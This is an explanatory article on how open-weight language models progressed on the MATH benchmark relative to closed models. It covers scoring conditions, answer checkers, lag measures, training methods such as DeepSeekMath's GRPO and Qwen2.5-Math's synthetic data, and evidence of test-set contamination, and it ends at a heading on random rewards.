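# Open-weight models on the MATH benchmark and their gap to closed models

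## The MATH benchmark and how the gap is measured

MATH is a collection of 12,500 problems from American high-school mathematics competitions. AI developers use it to test multi-step reasoning in language models, and for some years many of them published a MATH score with each new model. Because they tested so many models on the same problems, the scores also provide a long record of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service, or not at all. Open-weight models went from a few per cent on MATH in 2023 to near the maximum in early 2025. Closed models usually reached a given score first, but subtracting one published score from another is not enough to measure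 their lead.

### The problems and their subsets

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues built the MATH benchmark from problems in contests such as the AMC 10, the AMC 12 and the AIME (*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, 2021). It has 7,500 training problems and 5,000 test problems in seven subjects: prealgebra, algebra, number theory, counting and probability, geometry, intermediate algebra and precalculus. Each problem has a difficulty level from 1 to 5, relative to other problems in its subject. AIME problems are often level 5, while the first problems of the AMC 8, a contest for younger pupils, are often level 1.

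In one of the problems, a boy has a red, a green and a blue marble plus three identical yellow ones, and the task is to find how many different pairs he could pick. He can pick two yellows in one way, and there are six ways to pick two different colours out of four. The total is 7, which appears at the end of the written solution in a box made with a formatting command in LaTeX, a typesetting language used for mathematics.

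The box makes automatic grading possible. A program reads the model's answer from the box and compares it with the reference answer, after some reformatting so that 0.5 and 1/2 count as equal. The program doesn't grade the working, so a model that reaches the correct answer by bad reasoning gets the same credit as one that reasons well.

For a rough human comparison, Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 test problems to six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics solved 40%. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 90% and missed the rest because of small arithmetic errors.

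Scores on MATH can refer to the full test set of 5,000 problems or to either of two subsets. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) created one of these, MATH-500, while training models at OpenAI to check solutions for *Let's Verify Step by Step*. To reduce the risk of overfitting to the 7,500 training problems, they moved 4,500 test problems into their training data and kept the other 500, picked uniformly at random, for testing. The sample has much the same mix of subjects and difficulty levels as the full set and takes a tenth as much compute to run, but its scores are noisier. For a model that solves about half the problems, the random choice of problems gives a standard error of about two points.

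The other subset is MATH Level 5, the 1,324 test problems with the highest difficulty rating. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, chose it because models were not yet scoring near the maximum on it, and runs open and closed models on it itself. Level 5 is much harder than the full test. The August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 81.1% on the full test in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), from Alibaba's Qwen team, and 47% on Level 5 in Epoch AI's runs.

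### The first scores

In 2021 language models could solve almost none of these problems. GPT-3, OpenAI's closed model with 175 billion parameters, solved 5.2% after seeing a few examples. The best result Hendrycks and colleagues obtained was 6.9%, from a version of the smaller GPT-2 with extra training on mathematics exercises. OpenAI had already published GPT-2's weights, so closed models had no meaningful lead at this point. Accuracy rose so slowly with model size that, if the trend had continued, a model would have needed around 10^35 parameters to reach 40%. Hendrycks and colleagues called that impractical and looked to new algorithms instead.

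Fifteen months later, Google came close to 40% with a model of 5.4 × 10^11 parameters. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) introduced Minerva, which Google built by continuing the next-word training of PaLM, its general-purpose language model, on mathematical web pages and scientific papers. The largest version, Minerva 540B, scored 33.6%, compared with 8.8% for PaLM of the same size. Google never released the weights, and Minerva became the closed model that developers of the first open mathematics models tried to match.

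Minerva 540B has a second score, 50.3%, for which the researchers sampled 64 answers to each problem and submitted the most common one. Both scores are correct, and the 17-point difference between them comes from the test conditions alone. The two smaller Minerva models had 256 samples per problem. *Llemma* (Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) gives that number for its whole table of MATH voting results, which is wrong for Minerva 540B.

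### What moves a score when the model stays the same

Minerva's second score uses majority voting, which takes the most common answer among many sampled solutions. This works because wrong answers vary, while correct solutions usually reach the same answer. A simpler measure, pass@1, is the share of problems solved with a single answer each. Other methods make better use of extra samples. Lightman and colleagues reported 78.2% on their 500 problems as early as May 2023, but they generated 1,860 solutions per problem with a model built on GPT-4 and used a second model, trained to score solutions, to choose among them. Their result is therefore not comparable to a pass@1 score.

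A Python interpreter helps too. The model writes a short program for the calculation and the interpreter runs it, which removes most arithmetic and algebra errors. The table gives scores on the full test set under the three conditions. Besides Minerva and GPT-4, it includes one of Qwen's open models, two training stages of DeepSeekMath from the Chinese company DeepSeek (Shao, Wang and colleagues, *DeepSeekMath*, 2024), and Llemma, an early open model from academic researchers and the non-profit group EleutherAI. The "B" in a name stands for billions of parameters.

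| Model | One answer | Majority voting (samples) | One answer, with Python | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva 540B | 33.6% | 50.3% (64) | – | Lewkowycz and colleagues |
| Llemma 7B | 18.0% | 33.5% (256) | 21.5% | Azerbayev and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | 52.9% | – | 69.7% | Shao and colleagues |
| DeepSeekMath-Instruct 7B | 46.8% | – | 57.4% | Shao and colleagues |
| DeepSeekMath-RL 7B | 51.7% | 60.9% (64) | – | Shao and colleagues |
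| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | 85.9% | 88.6% (8) | 88.1% | Yang and colleagues |

These differences are large enough to reverse a ranking. With one answer each, DeepSeekMath-RL scores 1.2 points below GPT-4. But DeepSeekMath scores 8 points above GPT-4 when its answer is chosen by a vote over 64 attempts and GPT-4 still gets only one.

The prompt also matters, though its effect is harder to isolate. A few-shot prompt includes worked examples, while a zero-shot prompt contains only the problem and perhaps an instruction. Minerva's prompt had four examples, and the standard setting in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad suite of tests, has eight. Epoch AI gives none, but tells the model to finish with a line in a fixed format and awards no points for any other ending. A base model, which has only learned to continue text, can do badly under such rules for reasons that have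 little to do with mathematics. Azerbayev and colleagues saw an extreme case on two other tests, where the 7B version of Meta's Code Llama scored below random guessing, largely because it failed to finish with a valid answer.

Scores also depend on the program that checks the answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of automatic checkers and reports that the step of extracting the final answer from a model's output can alone shift MATH scores by up to 10 points. On MATH-500, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. At that rate, a model that solves 90% of the problems would score about 81%. Language-model checkers tend instead to accept wrong answers, and one accepted a third of them on the same problems. Epoch AI uses a language-model checker for its published plots, although it also runs two rule-based ones.

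Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested the checkers directly by rewriting reference answers without changing their meaning and counting how many rewrites each checker accepted. Four common set-ups accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites, and for two of them most of the failures came from white space and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer. This doesn't mean that MATH scores are off by 40 points, since real models do not produce such variants at the same rates. But any report of a score should state which checker was used, and developers rarely do this. The original MATH checker is not a safe default either, because a widely copied version of it wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected more answers than some newer checkers, according to the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025).

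Published scores for the same model are fairly consistent between papers, provided the comparison is between single answers without tools. Shao and colleagues reported 51.7% for their final DeepSeekMath model, and Yang and colleagues got 52.4% when they ran it themselves. Llemma 34B scored 25.0% in its developers' tests and 25.3% in DeepSeek's. A one-point difference between two papers therefore means little, but a ten-point difference is a reason to check the settings before attributing it to the model.

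### Score gap and lag

Two measures describe the distance between open and closed models. The score gap is the difference in percentage points between the best closed and the best open model on a given date. The lag is the number of months between the release of the first closed model to reach a given score and the release of the first open model to reach it.

Epoch AI's Level 5 results are suitable for measuring the gap because every model answered the same problems under the same prompt, although most closed models ran at a sampling temperature of 1.0 and many open ones at a less random 0.7. The first closed model to score above 20% was the GPT-4 version of 13 June 2023, with 21%. The first open model to do so was Mixtral 8x22B, from the French company Mistral, with 23% on 17 April 2024. The lag at the 20% threshold is therefore ten months. The best closed models in the table as of that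 April date scored 36%, so the score gap was 13 percentage points.

The table almost certainly gives the wrong date for Microsoft's open model WizardLM-2 8x22B, which scored 22%. The listed date, 26 February 2024, would cut the lag to eight and a half months. Three Mistral models in neighbouring rows have the same date, probably because of a copying error. It cannot be right for two of them, both called Ministral, since their version names point to October 2024. WizardLM-2 8x22B is also a tuned version of Mixtral 8x22B, so it is very unlikely to have come out seven weeks before that model. With an April release, the lag stays at about ten months.

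The figure is still less certain than it looks. "First open model" here means the first that Epoch AI tested, and the table omits DeepSeekMath, published in February 2024. DeepSeekMath nearly equalled GPT-4 on the full test, so it would probably have passed 20% on Level 5, which would make the lag about eight months. Qwen1.5 72B, another open model, reached 19% that same month and missed the threshold by a dozen or so problems. The date used for GPT-4, however, makes the lag look too short. OpenAI first released GPT-4 in March 2023, thirteen months before Mixtral. A fair estimate of the lag in this one example is therefore eight to thirteen months, and other thresholds give different lags.

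A lag spans two dates, so a chart of lags over time has to assign each one a single date. The usual choice is the open model's release date, which places the ten-month lag above at April 2024. Under this backward-looking convention, each lag shows how much earlier closed models had reached the level of the best open model at the time.

Dating each lag to the open model's release ensures that every lag on the chart is complete. Dating it to the closed model's release may seem more natural, since people mostly want to know when open models will match today's best, but a chart dated that way has to leave out lags that haven't ended. In mid-April 2024, for example, no open model in Epoch AI's table had matched the 36% that GPT-4 Turbo scored in November 2023, so the length of that lag was still unknown. With such cases left out, the most recent part of the chart contains only lags that ended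 quickly, and the lag appears to shrink even when it is constant.

The score gap has a different weakness. It shrinks as scores approach 100%, even if open models stay the same number of months behind. If open and closed models climb the same S-shaped (logistic) curve a fixed number of months apart, the ratio between their odds of solving a problem stays constant, where the odds are the share solved divided by the share unsolved. For example, if the closed model's odds are always three times the open model's, the open model scores 25% when the closed one scores 50%, a gap of 25 points. The gap falls to 15 points when they score 75% and 90%, and to 4 points when they score 94% and 98%.

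In Epoch AI's Level 5 results, the score gap fell from 29 points, when Microsoft's Phi-4 was the best open model Epoch had tested, to 2 points after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Some of that drop came from open models catching up, but a 2-point gap near the top of the scale is weak evidence of parity. The share of problems left unsolved is a better guide. In the example above, the open model at 94% still fails about three times as often as the closed one.

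## 2023 to early 2024: from a few per cent to half of MATH

Meta released the weights of Llama 2, a family of general-purpose language models, in July 2023. Azerbayev and colleagues tested the 7B version on MATH, and it solved 3.2% of the problems. By February 2024, an open-weight model of the same size had reached 51.7%, about one percentage point below GPT-4.

Developers tried two methods. Continued pretraining gives a base model more next-word training on mathematical text. Fine-tuning on synthetic data trains a model on problems and worked solutions written by a stronger model. Most of DeepSeekMath's 51.7% score came from continued pretraining.

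### More mathematical text

Google had shown with Minerva that continued pretraining worked, but it released neither the model nor its training data. Paster, Dos Santos and colleagues (2023) built *OpenWebMath*, a public substitute for the web pages in that data. They extracted 14.7 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from Common Crawl, an open archive of more than 200 billion pages.

Paster and colleagues put much of their work into recovering formulas. Many sites write equations between markers such as dollar signs, and a script typesets them when a browser loads the page. Common Crawl stores the page before the script has run, and most text-extraction tools mishandle the equations. Paster and colleagues wrote their own extractor, filtered the pages for quality and mathematical content, and removed duplicates and poor sites. In a small trial, a 1.4B model trained on the resulting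 dataset predicted MATH text better in all seven subjects than a model of the same size trained on 300 billion tokens of general text.

Azerbayev and colleagues combined these pages with 29 billion tokens of scientific papers and 11 billion tokens of mathematical code to make Proof-Pile-2, a corpus of 55 billion tokens. They used it to further train Code Llama, a version of Llama 2 trained on another 500 billion tokens of code. The 7B model trained on 200 billion tokens, more than three times the size of the corpus, and the 34B model on 50 billion. In October 2023 they released the weights of the resulting models, called Llemma, along with the data and training code.

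Extra training raised the 7B Llemma model's score on MATH from 4.5% to 18.0%, and the 34B model's from 12.2% to 25.0%. Azerbayev and colleagues concluded that Llemma beats Minerva at equal size, but only Llemma 7B and Minerva 8B, which scored 14.1%, are close enough in size to test this. Llemma 34B scored 2.6 points below Minerva 62B, with little more than half the parameters and less than half as much extra training.

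Web pages about mathematics often discuss contest problems, so parts of the MATH test set were likely to be in the corpus. Azerbayev and colleagues looked for any 30 consecutive tokens that a test problem or its solution shared with a training document. About 7% of the problem statements and 0.6% of the solutions had a match. They then read 100 of the matches to problem statements. In 49 of them, the page had a different solution with the correct answer, and in one it had the same solution as MATH. The other 50 pages had no solution, or a missing or wrong answer.

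The matches do not seem to have helped. Llemma 34B solved 60 of the 370 test problems with a match, about as many as it would have solved at its success rates on unmatched problems of the same difficulty. The 7B model, which trained on four times as many tokens and so had more chance to memorise, showed a similar pattern. This is good evidence about Llemma, but a search for exact matches misses reworded problems, and contamination was harder to assess in later models.

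DeepSeek went on to collect a much larger corpus from the same archive. Shao and colleagues did this with a classifier, a small program that scores how mathematical a page looks, and improved it in a loop:

1. They trained the classifier on 500,000 OpenWebMath pages as positive examples and 500,000 ordinary Common Crawl pages as negative ones.
2. They ran it over 40 billion pages, after removing duplicates, and kept those with the highest scores.
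3. They listed the websites where the classifier had picked more than a tenth of the pages. People then marked which sections of those sites were mathematical, such as the questions on the forum MathOverflow.
4. They added the pages that the classifier had missed in those sections to the positive examples, and trained it again.

The third step matters because a classifier trained only on OpenWebMath mostly finds pages that resemble OpenWebMath. After four rounds the corpus had 35.5 million pages and 120 billion tokens, and DeepSeek stopped because nearly 98% of it had already been collected by the end of the third. To keep out the test set, Shao and colleagues removed any text that shared a run of ten words with a benchmark problem or answer. This was stricter than Llemma's 30-token search, which measured the overlap but removed nothing.

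To compare the corpora, a copy of the same 1.3B model was trained on each one for 150 billion tokens. The last column gives the average number of passes over each corpus, calculated by dividing the number of training tokens by the size of the corpus.

| Training corpus | Size (tokens) | MATH score | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mathematical training | – | 3.0% | – |
| MathPile | 8.9 billion | 3.3% | 17 |
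| OpenWebMath | 13.6 billion | 8.9% | 11 |
| Proof-Pile-2 | 51.9 billion | 11.2% | 3 |
| DeepSeekMath Corpus | 120.2 billion | 13.6% | 1.2 |

The smaller corpora were at a disadvantage because a model learns less from a page it has already seen many times. But repetition does not explain the whole difference, since the model trained on DeepSeek's corpus was already ahead of the one trained on Proof-Pile-2 after 50 billion tokens, when neither had gone through its data more than about once.

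More surprisingly, MathPile, which is over 85% scientific papers, barely improved the model. A second corpus, made up only of papers, did no better and lowered the score of a 7B code model from 12.5% to 11.1%. Yet papers were standard in training data at the time and made up more than half of Proof-Pile-2. Shao and colleagues treated this result cautiously because they had not tested papers mixed with other data or on larger models, and they still used papers for a tenth of their final training mix.

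They also found that training on code before mathematics helped a little. The 1.3B model reached 15.3% with code first and 14.4% with general text first, a difference only slightly above the noise in a 5,000-problem test. For the full-size model, they started from DeepSeek's 7B code model and trained it on 500 billion tokens, just over half from the new corpus. Its score rose from 12.5% to 36.2%, above the 33.6% of Minerva 540B, which has 77 times as many parameters.

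### Problems written by other models

Fine-tuning needs problems with solutions, and people had written few of them. MATH has 7,500 training problems, and GSM8K, a set of easier school word problems, has about as many. In *WizardMath*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2023) made more problems from these with Evol-Instruct, a method in which a language model rewrites existing problems. Upward evolution makes a problem harder by adding a condition, making it more specific or requiring more steps. Downward evolution makes it easier or replaces it with an easier problem on another topic. Each round starts from the previous round's output, so one problem can lead to a series of increasingly difficult ones.

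The rewriting often goes wrong. One MATH problem asks for the smallest positive integer whose cube ends in 888, which is 192. The version meant to be harder also requires the cube to be divisible by 3, but 192 already meets this condition, so the problem is longer without being harder. Another rewrite removes the numbers from a question about the length of a snake, so it no longer has a definite answer.

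To deal with such cases, Luo and colleagues trained two reward models, which learn to score text. The details below come from a later version of the paper. For the first model, GPT-4 ranked each original problem together with its five rewrites, placing difficult and clearly defined problems higher, and the model learned to reproduce the ranking. For the second, a fine-tuned Llama 2 70B wrote five solutions to each problem, and GPT-4 judged every step. The reward model learned from these judgements to predict whether a step was correct.

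Both scores then guide reinforcement learning, in which the model writes solutions and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The reward is the problem's score multiplied by the lowest step score in the solution, so a single bad step is enough to make the reward low. In one example, a solution adds up the animals on a farm and in a zoo but leaves out the zoo's 20 sheep. The step scores fall from above 0.9 to 0.11 at the faulty addition, while a reward model that judged only the whole solution gave it 0.89.

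The rewritten problems contributed more than the reward models. The open base model Mistral 7B scored 12.9% before fine-tuning. Luo and colleagues got 15.1% when they fine-tuned it on only the original human-written training data, and 48.1% when they fine-tuned it on the rewritten problems. Reinforcement learning with the step scores then raised the score from 48.1% to 52.7%, and adding the problem scores raised it to 55.4%.

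Although the paper is dated 2023, the revised version, which reports 55.4% for Mistral 7B and 58.6% for Llama 2 70B, dates from September 2024 or later. It includes results for Qwen2.5-Math, which came out that month. The models that the team released in August 2023 scored much lower: 22.7% for the 70B version, 14.0% for the 13B and 10.7% for the 7B, according to the team's *WizardMath* model card on Hugging Face (2023). The 70B score was still an improvement on the 13.5% that Llama 2 70B had scored without this training.

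The teacher models also changed between the versions. In August 2023, ChatGPT and a Llama model the team had tuned for the task rewrote about 15,000 problems into 96,000, and ChatGPT judged the solution steps. For the revised version, GPT-4 rewrote the problems, wrote the solutions and did the judging, and the training set grew to 418,000 problems. Both 70B models started from Llama 2, so the 36-point difference between them came from the synthetic data and the training on it. When Luo and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with an open teacher, Llama 3 70B, the fine-tuned Mistral 7B scored 43.5% instead of 48.1%, so by 2024 most of the benefit was available without a closed teacher.

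In December 2023, the team released WizardMath 7B V1.1, which scored 33.0%. It was a tenth the size of the largest August model and scored ten points higher, but some of the gain came from replacing Llama 2 with Mistral 7B. MetaMath, which also fine-tuned models on rewritten problems, gives a rough idea of the effect of that change, as its 7B model scored 19.8% when built on Llama 2 and 28.2% when built on Mistral.

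Synthetic data also produced the strongest open result before DeepSeekMath. *Augmenting Math Word Problems via Iterative Question Composing* (Liu, 2025; first posted in January 2024) used one language model to repeatedly compose new questions from existing ones and another for rejection sampling, which keeps only the solutions that pass a check. The open model Qwen 72B reached 45.0% after fine-tuning on the resulting dataset.

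### Fine-tuning and GRPO in DeepSeekMath

DeepSeek fine-tuned its 7B base model on 776,000 problems in English and Chinese, with solutions in words, Python or a mixture of the two. This raised its MATH score from 36.2% to 46.8%. Some of the training data was also synthetic, since the English problems included some from MathInstruct, which was made partly with GPT models. Shao and colleagues do not report how much of the gain came from the synthetic data.

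Reinforcement learning provided the last five points. The usual algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a second network, often as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. An answer counts as good or bad relative to that estimate. Shao and colleagues replaced the second network with a simple average and called their method Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, each answer *i* receives a reward *r_i*, and its advantage is

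*A_i* = (*r_i* − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose the model writes four answers, two of them correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and each wrong one has (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1. Training makes every token in the correct answers more likely and every token in the wrong answers less likely, by equal amounts. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is +1.73 and the other three have −0.58 each, so a rare correct answer gets more weight. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from that problem.

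DeepSeek sampled 64 answers per problem, and a trained reward model gave each answer a graded score instead of a zero or one. As in PPO, a limit on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model kept the training stable. The training used about 144,000 problems from the part of the fine-tuning data related to GSM8K and MATH.

The model's MATH score rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. Its score on CMATH, a Chinese test that was not part of this stage, also rose, from 84.6% to 88.8%, so the improvement extended beyond the two benchmarks that were. In trials with a 1.3B model, GRPO also outperformed rejection sampling, which learns from correct answers but does not penalise wrong ones.

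The model may not have learned to solve new kinds of problem. Shao and colleagues had it answer each problem many times, before and after reinforcement learning. Its accuracy under majority voting rose, but the share of problems it answered correctly at least once did not. They concluded that GRPO had made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, and had not improved its underlying ability. They suspected this was partly because all the problems used for reinforcement learning came from the fine-tuning stage.

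### The distance to the closed models

The table lists the main open-weight results of the period, each with a single answer per problem and no tools.

| Date | Model | MATH score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Llama 2 7B | 3.2% | Azerbayev and colleagues |
| August 2023 | WizardMath 70B V1.0 | 22.7% | Hugging Face |
| October 2023 | Llemma 34B | 25.0% | Azerbayev and colleagues |
| December 2023 | WizardMath 7B V1.1 | 33.0% | Hugging Face |
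| January 2024 | Qwen 72B, fine-tuned on composed questions | 45.0% | Liu |
| February 2024 | DeepSeekMath-RL 7B | 51.7% | Shao and colleagues |

Shao and colleagues put GPT-4 at 52.9% and Google's Gemini Ultra at 53.2%, which leaves a gap of 1.5 points between Gemini Ultra and DeepSeekMath's 51.7%. They reported that DeepSeekMath's fine-tuned version, at 46.8%, was at least nine points ahead of every other open model. Their comparison left out the 45.0% result from the month before, which would have cut that lead to about two points.

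Reported scores for GPT-4 differ. The August 2023 version of *WizardMath* listed it at 42.5%. The revised paper distinguishes an early version of GPT-4 from the one released in March 2023 and gives the latter 52.6%, in line with DeepSeek's number. Liu describes the 45.0% model as better than the first GPT-4 of 2023, but that is true only against the lower figure. Against the higher figure, no open model had caught up with GPT-4 by February 2024, although DeepSeekMath came within about a point of it eleven months after GPT-4's release. Open models had taken longer to match Minerva 540B, which scored 33.6%. The first to pass it in DeepSeek's comparison was the original Qwen 72B, with 35.2%, about seventeen months after Google announced Minerva.

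DeepSeekMath was also a narrower model than GPT-4. Shao and colleagues reported that it was weaker than closed models at geometry and proofs, and that in a trial run it could not handle problems about triangles and ellipses. Worked examples in the prompt improved GPT-4's answers but not DeepSeekMath's. When both could use Python, GPT-4 led DeepSeek's fine-tuned model by 12 points.

By then, OpenAI had released a stronger model than the GPT-4 in this comparison. GPT-4 Turbo, which came out in November 2023, scored 15 points higher than the June 2023 version of GPT-4 in Epoch AI's runs on MATH Level 5. Shao and colleagues did not include it, so the gap to the best closed model was probably well above 1.5 points.

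## Mid-2024: Qwen's mathematics models, synthetic data and contamination

In August 2024, six months after DeepSeekMath, Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen2-Math. The largest version solved 84.0% of MATH with one answer per problem and no tools, 2.9 points more than OpenAI's GPT-4o under the same conditions. Qwen2.5-Math followed in September and reached 85.9%. Qwen trained both generations partly on problems and solutions that its earlier models had generated. In 2025, other researchers found that one of the models could complete many MATH test problems from memory, so part of its score may come from test problems in its training data.

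### How Qwen built the models

Yang and colleagues describe a process with four steps:

1. Qwen2-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose chat model, wrote mathematical problems with solutions. Qwen combined them with web pages, code, encyclopedia articles and exam questions in a corpus of 700 billion tokens.
2. Qwen continued the pretraining of its Qwen2 base models on this corpus, which produced Qwen2-Math. It then tuned them to answer questions and named the tuned models Qwen2-Math-Instruct.
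3. The 72B version of Qwen2-Math-Instruct wrote more problems and solutions. Together with additional web pages, books and code, they brought the corpus to over a trillion tokens.
4. Qwen repeated the training on the larger corpus, this time starting from its newer Qwen2.5 base models. The result was Qwen2.5-Math.

In the first step, the model that wrote the synthetic data had pages of good mathematical text as a reference. It either extracted and cleaned up an existing question and answer or wrote a new pair. Yang and colleagues do not report what share of either corpus is synthetic.

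Qwen fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math on about 1.1 million problems in English and Chinese. Some came from existing collections, including the MATH training set, and others were rewritten versions of these, much as in WizardMath. Models also wrote the 2.5 million solutions, which Qwen selected by rejection sampling. For problems with a reference answer, the best model available wrote several solutions and Qwen kept only those that reached that answer. The rewritten problems had no reference answer, so Qwen estimated it by a weighted majority vote among the solutions, then kept the solutions that a reward model scored highest. If the model makes the same mistake most of the time, the vote selects the wrong answer and the mistake enters the training data as a correct solution.

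The reward model learned from 618,000 problems with six solutions each. For every pair of a correct and a wrong solution to the same problem, training reduced the loss

−log σ(*s*_correct − *s*_wrong),

where *s* is the reward model's score and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*). The loss is small when the correct solution scores well above the wrong one. Qwen judged correctness by the final answer alone, so the reward model had no direct information about whether the steps were sound.

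The last stage was reinforcement learning with GRPO, the method introduced with DeepSeekMath. Yang and colleagues first sampled eight answers to each problem and kept only the problems with two to five correct answers, which left 66,000. They considered problems with fewer than two correct answers too hard for the model to learn from, and saw no need for further training on those with more than five. The filter also suits GRPO because it removes problems where every answer was correct or every answer was wrong.

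The reward for each answer was

*r* = σ(0.5*s*) + (*v* − 1),

where *v* is 1 if a program finds the final answer correct and 0 otherwise. If the reward model gives a solution a score of 2, the reward is 0.73 for a correct answer and −0.27 for a wrong one. Since σ always lies between 0 and 1, every correct answer earns more than every wrong one, and the reward model only ranks the answers within each group.

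### A brief lead over GPT-4o

The table gives the MATH scores that Yang and colleagues measured, all with one answer per problem. They gave the base models four worked examples and the tuned models none.

| Model | Base model | Tuned model | Tuned model with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math 1.5B | 44.4% | 69.4% | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 49.8% | 75.8% | 79.9% |
| Qwen2-Math 7B | 50.4% | 75.1% | – |
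| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 55.4% | 83.6% | 85.2% |
| Qwen2-Math 72B | 60.5% | 84.0% | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 66.8% | 85.9% | 88.1% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | – | 81.1% | – |

Qwen2-Math scored 15 points higher than the best earlier open model in the comparison, Qwen's general-purpose Qwen2-72B-Instruct, which scored 69.0%. A month later, the 7B version of Qwen2.5-Math came within half a point of the 72B Qwen2-Math. The 72B versions of both math models outscored GPT-4o, reversing the earlier gap.

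The reversal was limited in scope. Qwen built these models for mathematics alone, while GPT-4o is a general-purpose model. On OlympiadBench, a harder set of olympiad problems, Qwen2-Math 72B scored about the same as GPT-4o (43.0% against 43.3%), and only Qwen2.5-Math was clearly ahead, at 49.0%. The lead was also brief, because OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in the same month as Qwen2.5-Math.

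### What the synthetic data added

Between Qwen2-Math and Qwen2.5-Math, the 72B base model's MATH score rose by 6.3 points, and the smaller models' scores rose by about five. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence for the larger corpus. But they also switched to a better starting model and added more web pages, books and code, and they did not test these changes separately. Outsiders can't run those tests because Qwen released the weights but not the data.

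Tuning appears to have added much more, about 28 points for the 7B model, but part of that difference comes from the prompt. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested both 7B models on MATH-500 without worked examples or chat formatting. The base model scored 72.2% and the tuned model 83.6%, a difference of about 11 points. A base model usually needs examples to do this well. One likely reason Qwen's did not is that its pretraining corpus contained many questions followed by their solutions.

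Qwen's report lacks controlled comparisons, but other teams have run them on smaller models. In *MegaMath*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained copies of one 1B model on 5 billion tokens each of different mathematical text. Large open models produced the synthetic text by extracting questions and answers from web pages and filling in the missing steps, a method close to Qwen's. The table shows average scores on two groups of five tests. The first includes MATH and GSM8K, and the second has tests that are less directly about mathematics or give less stable results.

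| Training text | Mathematics tests | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered web pages | 28.3% | 19.6% |
| Synthetic, plain prompt | 39.2% | 19.5% |
| Synthetic, best prompt | 48.8% | 23.6% |

Training on synthetic text instead of web pages clearly improved results on the mathematics tests, and the wording of the prompt used to generate the text made almost as much difference. The best prompt asked for simple explanations and complete information. With the plain prompt, the gain did not carry over to the other tests, so some of it probably came from training on text in the same format as the test questions. The 1B model was also trained on text from models about 70 times its size, whereas Qwen2.5-Math 72B was trained on text from a model as large as itself and had less to gain from it.

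A second study, *MathCoder 2* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), measured the effect of synthetic data on MATH scores directly. The researchers had Llama 3.1 70B find calculations in mathematical texts, write out the conditions and result of each, and add a short Python program for it. They ran the programs and kept only those that produced the expected result, which left 2.7 billion tokens. Llama 3 8B scored 21.4% on MATH before any extra training, 34.7% after training on their other mathematical data, and 38.4% with the model-written calculations added.

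Lu and colleagues also asked Llama 3.1 70B to just rewrite the texts more clearly, to check whether any text from a strong model would have helped as much. In a trial with a 1.3B model, training on the rewritten texts gave 15.7% and training on the calculations gave 17.8%, so the content mattered as well as the quality of the writing. The 3.7-point gain they found with Llama 3 8B is a better guide to how much synthetic pretraining data helped Qwen, because it comes from a larger model and from MATH itself. It is still rough, since Qwen's models were stronger to begin with and its corpus was about 50 times as large.

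### Test problems in the training data

Qwen tried to keep the MATH test set out of its data. It removed training text that shared a run of 13 words or symbols with a test problem if the longest sequence common to both also made up more than 60% of the text. The filter caught near-copies within MATH itself, such as a training problem on the remainder when 1 + 2 + … + 10 is divided by 8, which matched a test problem that divides the same sum by 9. Depending on how Qwen calculated the percentage, however, the 60% condition could have let through a long web page that quoted one test problem.

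In July 2025, Wu and colleagues tested whether benchmark problems had leaked into models' training data by giving the models the first 60% of a problem's text and letting them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the text exactly for 54.6% of MATH-500 problems. Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's open model of similar size, did so for 3.8%. The table shows the share of problems whose text each base model completed exactly.

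| Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last two sets appeared after Qwen2.5-Math, and no model completed any of their problems, so a general ability to predict how a question continues can't explain the result on MATH-500. Qwen2.5-Math-7B must have been trained on many of the test questions, probably more than once. Qwen2.5-7B, the general model it started from, completed fewer than half as many questions, which suggests that much of the exposure came from the mathematical corpus, which Qwen had filtered. Wu and colleagues suspect that the questions came from code repositories that store benchmark problems with their official solutions. They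 found the same pattern in Qwen3, the next generation, whose 14B base model completed 43.6% of the questions.

Wu and colleagues also counted how often the continuation contained the correct answer. Given 60% of the question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B produced the correct answer 53.6% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 2.4% of the time. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the Llama base model got only 1.6% right even when given the whole question. Meta's tuned version, which can answer questions, got 15.0% right from partial questions.

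### Training on random rewards

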